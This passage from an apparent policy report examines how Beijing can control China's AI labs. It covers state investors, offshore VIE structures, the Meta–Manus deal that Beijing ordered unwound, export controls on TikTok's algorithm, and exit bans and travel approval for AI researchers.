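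Each respondent rated invented profiles of possible partners. The researchers randomly varied the profiles' features, including whether the partner had ties to the government. Respondents had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers would use their ratings to match them with real partners. Randomising the profiles matters because in ordinary data, government investors may end up with weaker firms for reasons unrelated to how much anyone wants to work with those investors.

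The average fund manager preferred investors without government ties. This preference was strongest among the best-performing private managers, and government-owned managers did not share it. In follow-up questions, the main reason managers gave was political interference in decisions. Any connections a government investor brought did not make up for that interference.

The experiment tested fund managers, not AI labs, so it applies to DeepSeek only by analogy. But it helps explain the structure of DeepSeek's rounds. If founders object to interference and not to the money, a partnership without votes lets them accept the money and avoid most of the interference. The experiment also suggests that the strongest labs will be the most reluctant to give the state votes, and that labs with fewer alternatives will give up more.

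Other research is more favorable to state investors. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares Chinese government venture funds with private ones. The government funds spread their money more widely across the country and backed firms that looked weaker at first, but those firms then grew faster than the ones that private funds chose. Private funds also tended to invest in firms after the firms' local governments had. Officials may know things about local firms that outsiders miss. Firms with a government shareholder may also get government contracts, which would make them grow without improving their technology.

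State shareholding has also become normal in Chinese private business. *Special Deals from Special Investors* (Bai, Hsieh, Song and colleagues, 2020) used registration records covering the owners of all Chinese firms. It found that state firms had typically invested directly in the largest private owners, and that private owners with state ties had invested in the next tier. The share of registered capital held by these state-connected owners rose by almost 20 percentage points between 2000 and 2019.

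So a state shareholder is weak evidence that officials run a lab. For a joint project, the effect of state ownership on the founder's incentives may matter more. A founder with state shareholders has more reason to listen when officials ask for something, but also more to lose if the project gives away technology those shareholders funded. China Mobile and CITIC Securities, which bought into DeepSeek at a valuation of about 600 billion yuan, would have a financial interest in opposing any plan to share its unreleased models with foreign labs for free.

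## Do offshore structures and foreign shareholders stand in the way?

ByteDance, Moonshot AI and several other labs, though not DeepSeek, have parent companies in the Cayman Islands. Foreign funds own shares in those parents, and Beijing has no authority over the Cayman company register. But Beijing could take over a lab without acquiring those shares, because most of the staff and all the Chinese licences are in China. Offshore ownership would make a takeover less attractive to Beijing, but it is a weak legal barrier.

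### How a variable interest entity works

China limits or bans foreign ownership in industries such as online news and internet services. Companies get round these limits with a variable interest entity (VIE), a company that the offshore parent controls only by contract. According to The Boston Globe's *China imposes curbs on foreign IPOs from restricted sectors* (2021), the internet company Sina and its bankers pioneered the structure for a share listing in 2000, and Beijing had still not formally endorsed it by 2021.

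1. The founder creates a parent company in the Cayman Islands, and foreign investors buy shares in it.
2. The parent sets up a wholly foreign-owned subsidiary in China, often through a Hong Kong company. The subsidiary can employ people and own code but cannot hold the restricted licences.
3. Chinese citizens, usually the founder or senior managers, own a separate Chinese company that holds those licences. They are nominees, meaning that they hold the shares on the parent's behalf.
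4. The subsidiary signs contracts with the licensed company and its nominees. These pass profit and control up to the parent.

Alibaba's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2026), which contains its annual report for American investors, describes five contracts.

| Contract | What it gives the foreign-owned subsidiary |
|---|---|
| Loan | The nominees owe it the money they used to fund or buy the licensed company |
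| Call option | It can have the company cancel the nominees' capital and can subscribe for new capital itself |
| Proxy | It chooses who casts the nominees' votes and appoints directors |
| Pledge | It can sell the nominees' stake if they break the contracts |
| Services | It receives a fee that takes nearly all the company's profit |

In the year to March 2026, Alibaba's main VIEs paid 21.5 billion yuan in these fees. The fees used up all their operating profit and left them with an operating loss of 187 million yuan on revenue of about 133 billion.

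### Who owns ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, owns 21 percent of its Cayman parent, according to Fortune (2024), and global institutions own most of the rest. In China, however, Zhang controlled most of the shares in the registered company, according to corporate records reviewed for The Wire China's *Who Really Owns ByteDance* (2020). ByteDance's own chart, which Fortune (2023) describes, connects the Beijing company behind Douyin to the parent by contract. ByteDance has said that this Beijing company holds some of the licences its Chinese platforms need (South China Morning Post).

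Alibaba's shareholders are mostly public investors in New York and Hong Kong. They own none of the licensed companies, and Alibaba warns that they may never be able to own them under current Chinese law. Four Alibaba partners or managers ultimately own the VIEs for Taobao, Tmall and the cloud business, through a holding company and two partnerships. One of the four, Xiaofeng Shao, is almost certainly the former secretary of Alibaba's party committee.

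Alibaba depends on its VIEs far less than Weibo, which gets most of its revenue through its own. Alibaba's main VIEs brought in about 12 percent of its revenue in the year to March 2026. Alibaba keeps most of its assets in subsidiaries it owns through shares.

MiniMax is a Cayman company with its headquarters in China, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Until June 2025 it had a VIE, because its apps and websites needed an internet licence and foreigners may own at most half of most companies that hold one. It then bought the VIE outright for 9.9 million yuan. Two domain names and a share in two software copyrights went to new companies that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, owns with an employee. Those companies now hold the licences and sell technical services to MiniMax.

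The Cayman parent fully owns the Shanghai and Beijing companies that develop MiniMax's models. MiniMax's Chinese lawyers advised that only the apps and websites fell under the foreign ownership limits. Foreigners could therefore own the model-training business, and the company needed Chinese nominees only to put its products online.

### What a takeover would touch

Beijing could pressure any of the people and companies in a VIE that are in China. Regulators could cancel the licences or move them to another company. Officials could tell the nominees, who are Chinese citizens, to transfer their shares or ignore the proxy. The foreign investors would still own their Cayman shares, but the parent would lose control of the licensed business and its profits.

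The parent would then have to enforce its contracts in China, under Chinese law. Alibaba admits that no court has tested its own contracts. China's Supreme People's Court has ruled both ways on similar arrangements. In 2012 it voided an arrangement in which Chinachem, a Hong Kong company, had paid a mainland firm to hold shares in Minsheng Bank for it. The court found that the arrangement evaded limits on foreign investment in banks, and awarded Chinachem 40 percent of the value of the shares and dividends. In 2016 the court refused to void an agreement through which Ambow, an education company listed in New York, had used a VIE to acquire a school.

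Both disputes were between private parties. A nominee who broke a contract on official orders would have a much better defence, and few judges would want to rule against the officials.

However, seizing the licensed company would not give Beijing the whole lab. MiniMax's researchers and code are in companies that the Cayman parent owns through shares, and much of Alibaba's AI work probably is too. Foreign shareholders have their strongest legal claim over these companies, under the Foreign Investment Law and, for some funds, an investment treaty. Beijing would find it easier to have the founder set up a new Chinese company and move the engineers, code and licences into it, for which there is a precedent.

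### Alipay in 2011

Alipay, the payment service that later became Ant, belonged to Alibaba. Alibaba's largest shareholders were then America's Yahoo, with about 43 percent, and Japan's SoftBank, with about 30 percent. In 2009 Alibaba began moving Alipay into a Chinese company controlled by Jack Ma. In June 2010 the central bank announced that payment companies would need a licence and that it would write separate rules for those with foreign investment. Alibaba completed the transfer that August, and Ma's company paid about 330 million yuan (about $50 million) for Alipay.

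Alibaba at first controlled Alipay by contract, as in an ordinary VIE. Early in 2011 Ma ended the contracts. He said the central bank had asked licence applicants to declare any foreign control, including control by contract, and that keeping the contracts would have put the licence at risk. Yahoo told its investors in May that it had learned of this only on 31 March. Alibaba replied that its board, which included directors from Yahoo and SoftBank, had discussed the transfer in 2009.

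Alipay and Tencent's payment company both got their licences on 26 May 2011. A Cayman parent controlled Tencent's company by contract, which weakens Ma's claim that he had no choice but to end foreign control of Alipay. The central bank may have treated the two companies differently, or Ma may have used an unclear rule to take a valuable business out of foreign hands.

The foreign shareholders did get some compensation through Alibaba. A July 2011 settlement entitled Alibaba to 37.5 percent of Alipay's value if Alipay went public or was sold, with a minimum of $2 billion and a maximum of $6 billion. The minimum was about 40 times what Ma's company had paid for Alipay. Later agreements replaced these terms, and in 2019 Alibaba took a 33 percent stake in Ant.

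Ma had good reason to settle, because Yahoo and SoftBank still owned most of Alibaba and he would need foreign investors again. An official moving a lab into a joint project would have less reason to offer such terms. Alipay is still the closest precedent for taking a company away from foreign owners without expropriating it. The government issued a licensing rule, and Ma, its Chinese founder, moved Alipay out of foreign ownership.

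### The tutoring ban of July 2021

The order to private tutoring companies came from the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. It made the companies non-profits and barred them from raising money on the stock market. It also prohibited foreign investors from holding stakes in them, including through VIEs, and required officials to correct existing violations.

Investors learned of the document on 23 July 2021. That day in New York, shares in TAL Education fell by 71 percent, Gaotu by 63 percent and New Oriental by 54 percent. The government had taken no action on the offshore shares, and it paid the shareholders nothing.

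This case is better evidence than Alipay of what foreign owners can lose, because the state acted openly against a whole industry and did not settle. It is less useful as evidence about seizing a lab. The state wanted tutoring companies to do less business, so it did not matter if their best teachers left, but it would want an AI lab to keep working.

### What Chinese law says about VIEs

The commerce ministry tried to settle the status of VIEs in 2015. Its draft foreign investment law counted control by contract as foreign investment, which would have brought VIEs under the ownership limits unless Chinese citizens actually controlled them. The law passed in 2019 does not mention VIEs, but its definition of foreign investment includes other forms specified in laws or State Council rules, so the State Council could add VIEs without a new law.

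The omission lets VIEs survive, but it also weakens their owners' legal position. If the state takes a VIE, an owner seeking the compensation the law promises would probably have to argue that control by contract is foreign investment, which could mean the owner had been breaking the ownership limits all along.

Those limits are strict in the most sensitive industries. Since January 2022, companies in sectors closed to foreign investment have needed official clearance to list abroad. Foreigners may then own at most 30 percent in total and 10 percent each, and may take no part in management. The Boston Globe reported that these rules applied only to new listings. If Beijing applied them to ByteDance, its foreign shareholders would have to sell a large part of their stake.

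### Bringing the labs back onshore

Before 2023, Chinese businesses with an offshore parent could list abroad without the securities regulator's approval. Rules that took effect on 31 March 2023 now cover these businesses even if the parent is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The rules apply to any company that has at least half its revenue, profit or assets in China and either does most of its business there or has mostly Chinese managers.

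The regulator then began to discourage offshore parents altogether. In March 2026 it said it had told some companies with offshore parents to unwind the structure before listing in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *China restricts some overseas-incorporated firms from Hong Kong IPOs*. Bankers call such companies "red chips", a term that covers both VIEs and businesses that an offshore parent owns through shares. An offshore parent does not make a company independent of the state. China Mobile, a state company, also listed in Hong Kong this way, according to The Straits Times' *China clamps down on key route to Hong Kong IPOs*.

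Officials made the change to see how companies used the money they raised, according to Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026). Industry sources cited by South China Morning Post (2026) said officials also wanted to prevent asset sales from escaping their scrutiny. ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* quotes a banker who said officials looked hardest at sectors such as AI and biotechnology. The law firm Withers connects the policy to Beijing's order against Meta's purchase of Manus.

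In June the regulator still allowed Momenta, a self-driving company with a Cayman parent, to list in Hong Kong (Qi, 2026, *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown*). But Momenta dates from 2016, before the 2023 rules. In November the regulator told law firms that red chips set up after those rules must move their parent to China before listing offshore, according to unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026).

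The effect on approvals is clear, but its size is uncertain. AsiaOne reports that the regulator cleared 50 red chips for Hong Kong listings in 2025 and six in 2026, up to late November. The same article cites a law firm's count for 2025 that implies only about 26 companies with any kind of offshore parent. Even by that lower count, approvals fell by about three-quarters.

StepFun, founded in spring 2023, is reportedly moving its parent to China to prepare for a listing. Moonshot AI was founded the same spring, so the new policy may well apply to it too. MiniMax, whose parent was set up in 2021, had already listed in January 2026.

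In April 2026 the NDRC and other regulators also told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American investment unless the government approved it, according to *China is restricting top AI firms including Moonshot, StepFun, and ByteDance* (Drecksler, 2026). The source is a newsletter's summary of other reporting, but it fits the official moves on listings.

Moving a lab's parent onshore can be expensive because the Chinese businesses have to change hands. It also puts foreign investors under Chinese currency rules when they sell their shares. Beijing already had some influence over money sent to offshore parents. Chinese residents who own an offshore holding company must register it with the foreign exchange authorities, and if they don't, its Chinese subsidiaries may be unable to send it profits. China Briefing's *China ODI Regulations 2026* (2026) reports that this year's new rules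 on outbound investment affect such holding companies and their staff share plans.

### Do foreign shareholders deter a takeover?

Beijing has reason to worry about scaring away foreign capital. A week after the tutoring ban, the American securities regulator stopped clearing new listings by Chinese companies until they disclosed more about their VIEs. By then, a senior Chinese securities official had reportedly told international bankers that the ban was aimed only at tutoring and that companies could still list in the United States. That December, his agency said publicly that VIEs could list abroad if they met its requirements.

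Foreign owners could also sue outside China and pursue assets there. When Unigroup collapsed, its offshore bondholders needed a separate settlement under foreign law. ByteDance has businesses around the world, and Singapore subsidiaries run some of MiniMax's products. Beijing could not take over those overseas operations with an order to the Chinese staff, and other governments could retaliate by freezing them or restricting Chinese companies.

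A lab's employees might deter a takeover more than its foreign funds do. Before MiniMax listed, it had set aside about 7.5 percent of its shares for staff, all in the Cayman parent. If Beijing moved the business out of that parent, it would wipe out the value of the shares held by the researchers it most wanted to keep. Beijing could give them shares in the new company instead, but they would have to trust the government not to do the same thing again.

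The opposing argument is that a VIE makes a takeover easier. Foreign investors own no shares in the licensed company, so the state doesn't have to buy them out, and the contracts bind the nominees but not the government. Founders know this, so they have a strong reason to cooperate before officials act. The threat of losing foreign money is also weakening, because Washington and Beijing both restrict American investment in Chinese AI and state-linked investors are supplying more of the capital.

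The evidence suggests that foreign shareholders protect VIEs in general better than they protect any one company. Beijing reassured the market in 2021, but it did not withdraw the tutoring order. Beijing could probably take over one lab without a lasting loss of foreign investment if it paid the shareholders and called the case exceptional. Taking over several at once would be much harder to present as an exception.

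Foreign shareholders would matter more in a joint project, because some of them might come from partner countries. American funds own part of ByteDance, so the United States could make fair payment to them a condition of joining. Beijing could avoid the issue by leaving ownership unchanged and having the lab sign a contract with the project. Directors of a Cayman parent must act in the company's interests, so they would have to show that the lab was getting something in return for its models and its researchers' time.

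## Can Beijing stop an AI company from being sold or moved abroad?

Beijing can stop most sales of Chinese AI companies to foreigners, even after the company has moved abroad and the buyer has paid. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to give up Manus, a start-up with its headquarters in Singapore and a holding company in the Cayman Islands. By September Manus was independent again. The order worked largely because Meta, the founders and the other investors all had something to lose in China. Such an order would have much less force against people without ties to China.

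### How Manus left China

Butterfly Effect started in Wuhan and Beijing. In March 2025 it released Manus, an AI agent that can do tasks such as market research or coding with little human help. Chinese state media and commentators celebrated it as the next DeepSeek, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Unlike DeepSeek, Butterfly Effect did not train leading models. Manus ran on models from Anthropic and others.

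Manus's early investors included Tencent and two Chinese venture capital firms, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China). In spring 2025 the American firm Benchmark invested and became the largest shareholder. Senator John Cornyn publicly attacked Benchmark that May, according to Fortune (2025).

Washington had restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies since January 2025. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes how these restrictions push start-ups to leave China. The institutions that invest in venture funds worry about exposure to China, so the funds ask start-ups to move key staff out and stop serving Chinese customers. Some contracts also require the start-up to buy back the investor's shares if regulators intervene. Benchmark's contract with Manus is not public, but Manus moved its staff and left the Chinese market.

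In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore, laid off much of its Chinese team and set up new holding companies in Singapore and the Cayman Islands. Meta announced on 29 December that it was buying Manus. Neither company published the price, which most reports put at about $2 billion. Mint's *How Meta’s newest acquisition target got around worries* gives $2.5 billion, including $500 million to persuade employees to stay. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

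According to Mint, the deal surprised officials in Beijing. Some disliked it because it gave the United States technology that Chinese engineers had developed, and because other start-ups might make similar deals. Mint also judged that Beijing had few tools to influence the deal, since Manus was now based in Singapore. This view was common at the time but proved wrong within four months.

### The order of 27 April

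The commerce ministry began an inquiry in January 2026, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). Officials said publicly that they were considering export controls and rules on sending data abroad. Before the inquiry ended, the Financial Times reported that China had stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving the country.

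On 27 April, the NDRC's office for foreign investment security review prohibited the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project" and told the parties to revoke the deal. Its one-sentence decision gave no reasons. State television said the ban was aimed at companies that go abroad by "taking a bath", or washing off their Chinese identity.

Meta had closed the deal about four months earlier. Manus's employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, the former shareholders had received their money, and Meta had built much of the technology into its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Manus weighs raising $1.3b to unwind Meta takeover*.

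Separating the two companies took another four months. Meta cut its operational ties with Manus in June. On 11 August Manus announced that it would soon be independent and that some users' data from 29 December onwards had to be deleted to satisfy regulators, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. It formally resumed independent operations on 1 September, still under its founders, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*.

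An order like this can return a company and its staff more easily than it can undo what the buyer has learned. Meta's engineers had months to study how Manus worked, and there is no public account of what they had to delete.

### Who owns Manus now

The three founders, Xiao Hong, Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao, first considered raising about $1 billion from outside investors, adding money of their own, and then turning Manus into a Chinese joint venture and listing it in Hong Kong. Regulators wanted the shareholding to return exactly to what it had been before the sale, so they rejected the new investors, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in IT之家's *Manus 母公司蝴蝶效应宣布完成超 5 亿美元新一轮融资，腾讯、红杉中国等继续加持*. The founders therefore bought the company back with Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund at a valuation of $2 billion.

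Benchmark did not take part. Tencent acquired Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder, according to a person close to Manus cited in Caixin Global's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). The old shareholding was therefore not fully restored, because a Chinese company replaced an American fund as the biggest investor. Regulators at least accepted the change, which suited their wider effort to keep American money out of AI companies.

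Tencent probably doesn't control Manus. While Tencent was still negotiating, *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026) reported that it would hold only a minority stake. IT之家 calls Tencent the largest outside institutional investor, so the founders could own more.

The buyers seem to have got a good price. Manus's revenue was running at about $100 million a year when Meta bought it and about $500 million by June 2026, according to a report by The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The buyers therefore paid about 4 times annual revenue, while Meta had paid 20 times. In October Manus raised more than US$500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and the old investors. It did not disclose a valuation, but Bloomberg had reported that the round could value it at $4 billion, according to UA.News' *Manus raises over $500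 million after Meta deal was scrapped*. If so, Manus was valued at twice what the buyers had paid Meta for it months earlier.

None of the named buyers is a state body, and the state does not appear to have paid anything. Beijing changed the ownership of a $2 billion company by cancelling a contract and letting private investors provide the money. Expropriation would have required a statute and compensation.

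Manus is also coming back to China in other ways. 张 reports in *Manus母公司蝴蝶效应完成逾5亿美元融资，腾讯、红杉中国跟投* that it advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing, on the day it announced the October funding, and that it is building a team for a Chinese version of its product. It is less clear where Manus is legally based. 可 (2026), in *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投*, names Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology as its parent, but Morgan Lewis says Manus dissolved its original Chinese company before the sale. Either the founders have set up a new company in Beijing, or the old one never closed.

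### Why officials chose the security review

The order gave no reasons, so the best explanations of why officials chose this legal route come from outside lawyers. Those from O'Melveny and Morgan Lewis largely agree. The Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021, cover foreign investment in defence and in a broad set of other important sectors, including information technology, internet services and "key technologies". Officials decide whether an investment may affect national security, and the technology doesn't have to be on a list. They can review a deal that nobody reported to them and order the parties to undo one that has already closed.

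The table compares this with the other tools that officials reportedly considered.

| Tool | What officials would have to show | Could it undo the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment security review | That the deal may affect national security | Yes |
| Technology export controls | That Manus exported a listed technology without a licence | No |
| Data transfer rules | That it sent protected data abroad unlawfully | No |
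| Merger control | That the deal harmed competition, in a published and reasoned decision | Yes, but after a long review |

Meta also had nowhere to appeal in China. Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes a lawful security review decision final.

Beijing's legal position is weakest on jurisdiction. The Measures define foreign investment as investing, directly or indirectly, within China, but Meta bought an offshore group run from Singapore. Morgan Lewis thinks the NDRC looked past the offshore structure and considered where Manus developed the technology, where its engineers gained their skills, and how the intellectual property left China. O'Melveny sees a hint of this in the NDRC's use of the word "project", which let it avoid naming a particular company.

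Both readings are plausible, but the one-sentence order supports them only indirectly. A simpler possibility is that the Beijing company still existed when Meta bought the group. Meta would then have indirectly acquired a Chinese business, which the Measures cover on any reading, and the order would be a much weaker precedent against a company that had closed everything in China. The company register should show when the Beijing company was founded and whether it ever closed.

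O'Melveny says the Manus sale was the first completed deal that China ordered the parties to unwind under the 2021 rules. One case cannot show how far the NDRC would go with a smaller or less famous company. Manus had been a national success story, and its sale to an American technology giant was embarrassing in a way that most sales would not be.

### Export controls and the TikTok sale

China's export controls apply to a technology no matter who owns the company. The government's catalogue lists technologies that nobody may export and others that need a licence, and anyone can freely export technologies that aren't listed. Exporting a restricted technology without a licence can lead to confiscation of the income, a fine of up to five times that income, or criminal prosecution.

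In August 2020 Beijing used the catalogue against President Trump's order that ByteDance sell TikTok's American business. On 28 August China's commerce and science ministries added several AI technologies to the restricted list, including the personalised recommendation of content based on data analysis. TikTok's value depends heavily on an algorithm of this kind. ByteDance said it would comply and applied for an export licence in September. Under the deal it then negotiated with Oracle and Walmart, it would have kept the algorithm and let Oracle inspect the source code. The deal lapsed after American courts blocked the ban on the app and Trump left office.

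The listing mattered again when Washington revived its demand for a sale. In March 2023 the commerce ministry said that selling TikTok would involve exporting technology and would need Beijing's approval. Congress required a sale in 2024, but in the January 2026 deal ByteDance licensed the algorithm and kept ownership of it.

So Beijing got most of what the 2020 listing was meant to protect, but the listing was not the only cause. It gave ByteDance legal grounds to refuse a full sale and gave Beijing a place in the negotiations. ByteDance also had its own reasons to keep an algorithm that it also uses in China, and Trump wanted an agreement. The two governments settled the outline in trade talks in 2025.

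The same tool was a poor fit for Manus. According to Morgan Lewis, the catalogue, including its July 2025 update, has no specific entry for large language models, generative AI or AI agents, and the recommendation entry does not neatly cover software that plans tasks and uses tools. Officials might have tried to apply the 2020 entry on AI interactive interfaces, but only by stretching its meaning. Even then, they could have punished the export but not cancelled the share sale.

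The export controls on 23 AI technologies that the commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 could fill part of this gap. They would let Beijing object when a company moves code or know-how abroad, long before anyone offers to buy the company. They would work less well on a lab that publishes its models, because anyone abroad can already download them.

### American money

In April 2026, officials reportedly told Moonshot AI and StepFun to refuse American capital that had not been approved, which would remove one of the reasons for moving abroad. Early accounts said that ByteDance had received the same instructions, but Reuters corrected its report to say that officials had decided on restrictions for ByteDance and had not told the company. A Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times likewise describes a decision to bar ByteDance and Moonshot from taking American capital without approval.

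The difference matters as evidence of how window guidance works, because a decision that officials keep private can change what a company does only if the company learns of it another way, such as from the press. ByteDance has now read about the decision, so the leak may have had much the same effect as an instruction.

The instructions make sense given what happened at Manus, which took money from an American fund, left China within a few months, and then found an American buyer. It is hard to say how much the instructions change, because an American fund that wanted to invest in Moonshot would already have to check whether the US government allowed it.

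The law firm Morgan Lewis argues that Chinese and American controls now reinforce each other. Before the Manus order, investors could reasonably argue that a start-up which had left China was no longer Chinese under the American rules. Beijing's claim of authority over such a company gave Washington a reason to treat it as Chinese. A start-up that moves to Singapore could then lose its Chinese market without gaining secure access to American money. Law firms have some reason to stress this kind of risk because they earn fees advising on it, but the logic is sound.

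### Order No. 837

The security review applies when a foreign buyer appears, and by then the company may have been abroad for months. State Council Order No. 837, in force since 1 July 2026, covers the earlier step, when a Chinese company invests abroad or sets up a new base there. Previously, the main rules on such investments came from the NDRC and the commerce ministry. Those rules require companies to report most projects and seek approval for sensitive ones.

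Order No. 837 ranks above a ministry rule, so it can carry heavier penalties. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a ministry rule can create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. A State Council regulation can create any administrative penalty except detention, including large fines, confiscation and the suspension of a business. Order No. 837 sets its own penalties for breaches.

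Article 13, which covers sending technical staff abroad, comes closest to what Manus did. Manus's main asset was a small group of engineers, and moving them to Singapore made the company attractive to Meta. A regulator that learns of such a move in time can question the company before the engineers leave. Under the older rules, officials could see money leaving but had less control over people.

The order still regulates what companies do. An engineer who resigns and takes a job in Singapore is not making an investment, and neither is a founder who starts a company there with savings earned abroad. The order would be hard to apply to a lab that shrank in China while a separate one grew elsewhere, unless officials could prove that the two were connected.

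### What the firm and its founders leave behind

An NDRC order has no force of its own outside China. Courts in Singapore and the United States generally do not enforce another government's regulatory orders, so Meta could have ignored this one and kept the company. Morgan Lewis attributes Meta's compliance to the remaining ties to China. How well Beijing can enforce such an order depends on the buyer's business in China, the founders' personal and family ties there, and whatever staff, data or customers the company still has in the country.

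Meta had the most money at stake. Its social networks are blocked in China, but Chinese companies paid it about $18 billion in 2024 to advertise to customers abroad, roughly nine times what it paid for Manus. Beijing could have pressured those advertisers. There are no public reports that it threatened to, and it may not have needed to.

The founders had families, reputations and future careers in China, and two of them reportedly could not leave. Tencent does almost all of its business under Chinese licences. It had already received its share of Meta's money and then helped to buy the company back. ZhenFund and HSG invest mainly in Chinese start-ups and depend on officials' goodwill when those start-ups want to list.

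Because all these ties were present at once, it is unclear which mattered most. Some future sales would involve fewer. If the founders had foreign passports and families abroad, the company had no staff or customers in China, and the buyer sold nothing there, Beijing could do little except ban the parties from a market where they did no business. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not offer their services in China, so as buyers they would have less to fear than Meta did, although their suppliers and investors might not welcome a dispute.

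Few of China's leading labs could get into that position quickly. Even Moonshot, which has an offshore parent, has its main office in Beijing. Such a lab would have to move hundreds of people, replace its Chinese customers and investors, and find computing power under American export rules, all before regulators noticed. Manus could move quickly in 2025 because it was small, it rented other companies' models, and officials did not yet expect such a move.

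The same powers would apply to foreign partners in a joint project if they took shares in a Chinese lab. According to Morgan Lewis, "material influence" over a company's staff, finances, technology or operations may be enough to trigger a security review, even without control. After Meta lost Manus, a foreign partner would probably want written clearance before investing. The rules allow parties to file voluntarily, and a full review can take up to 150 working days, or about seven months. If Beijing supported the project, officials could approve the investment much faster, but they could also review it again if they later decided that the terms had changed.

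## Can Beijing keep AI researchers from leaving?

Engineers can take jobs abroad even if Beijing blocks the sale of their lab, so Beijing also controls who may travel. It can lawfully bar almost any Chinese citizen from leaving by judging them a risk to national security. In 2026 officials reportedly began requiring selected staff at private AI firms to get approval before going abroad. These controls can probably keep well-known researchers in China, but can't make them work productively, and they give Chinese researchers overseas a reason to stay there.

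Press reports often run together exit bans, travel approval and passport holding, which have different legal bases.

### Exit bans

An exit ban stops a named person from leaving China even with a valid passport. The broadest power comes from Article 12 of the National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012). The article lets State Council departments bar any citizen who "may endanger national security or interests". The person need not have broken a law, and the article sets no time limit. Other laws and State Council regulations can add grounds, and the table lists those most likely to affect an AI researcher.

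| Legal basis | Who decides | Whom they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Espionage Law | Ministry of State Security | Citizens whose departure could harm national security or cause major losses to national interests |
| Counter-Espionage Law | State security organs at provincial level or above | Espionage suspects |
| Supervision Law | Anti-corruption investigators, with approval at provincial level or above | People under investigation and others connected with the case |
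| State Council Order No. 841 | Commerce ministry and other State Council departments | Citizens who break export-control or technology-trade rules, if this may endanger industrial or technological security |

Order No. 841, published as the State Council's *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), took effect on 15 September. Article 4 sets no limit on the length of exit bans for breaches of the technology rules, but bans for some other offences, such as obtaining travel documents by fraud, must last between six months and three years. Officials explained that some people had left China in breach of the rules and then illegally transferred technology abroad, according to Xinhua's *三部门负责人就《国务院关于出境入境管理的规定》答记者问* (2026).

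*《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), by the Japanese export-control organisation CISTEC, interprets Article 4 as a clear legal basis for banning people who threaten national security from leaving, even if they have broken no export rule. That stretches the text, because every ground in Article 4 requires some kind of unlawful conduct. Officials would still have to use the older laws to stop someone who is considered a risk but has done nothing unlawful.

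Under Article 6, the body that imposes a ban must give the person written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and how to challenge it. It may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, in which case the person might learn of the ban only at the airport. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), warned that officials define national security so broadly that people could easily lose even these protections.

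The order does not add a general requirement for ordinary travellers to get exit approval, according to *841 号令深度解读* by the lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026). The CAC said the rules target illegal cross-border activity, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

### Travel approval under the State Secrets Law

The State Secrets Law requires people in posts with access to state secrets to get approval before they travel. The 2010 version already contained this requirement, according to NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024). Under Article 45 of the current version, officials must refuse approval if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests.

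The 2024 revision extended the travel limits to people who have left such a post. Under Article 46, they may not take a job or go abroad in breach of the rules during a "declassification" period, whose length the law does not set. Article 43 now also provides for benefits or compensation to people whose rights suffer because of secrecy rules.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a private AI lab. Phoebe Zhang's *China to tighten its state secrets law* described the 2023 draft as a rule for state employees. The final text also covers companies that do secret work, such as weapons research, and Article 13 lists science and technology among the possible subjects of state secrets. An engineer at Alibaba could therefore need approval if the company had a secret contract or if officials had classified part of its research.

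Only authorised bodies can classify information, so a lab cannot turn its trade secrets into state secrets just by calling them that. DeepSeek's published models are also hard to treat as secret, though its unreleased work would be easier to classify.

### Passports in the employer's safe

Employers that hold passports have the weakest legal position. The Passport Law prohibits anyone from unlawfully withholding a passport, and the Labour Contract Law bars employers from keeping workers' identity cards or other documents. Courts, the police and state security agencies may seize a passport when a case requires it, but companies may not.

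State-owned companies have long held their senior executives' passports under rules for officials, but no published rule extends this practice to private firms. A private company could say that its staff handed over their passports voluntarily, and few employees who wanted to keep their jobs would dispute that in court.

### From advice to approval

The controls on AI researchers began as advice. In early 2025 Chinese authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* dates the advice to March. The authorities reportedly feared that travellers would leak technical information, that American companies would acquire Chinese technology, or that Washington would detain executives to gain diplomatic leverage.

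DeepSeek's staff began surrendering their passports at about the same time. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* (May 2026) dates this to March, shortly after the release of R1, but also describes the controls as beginning "earlier this year". R1 came out in January 2025, so March 2025 is more likely than March 2026.

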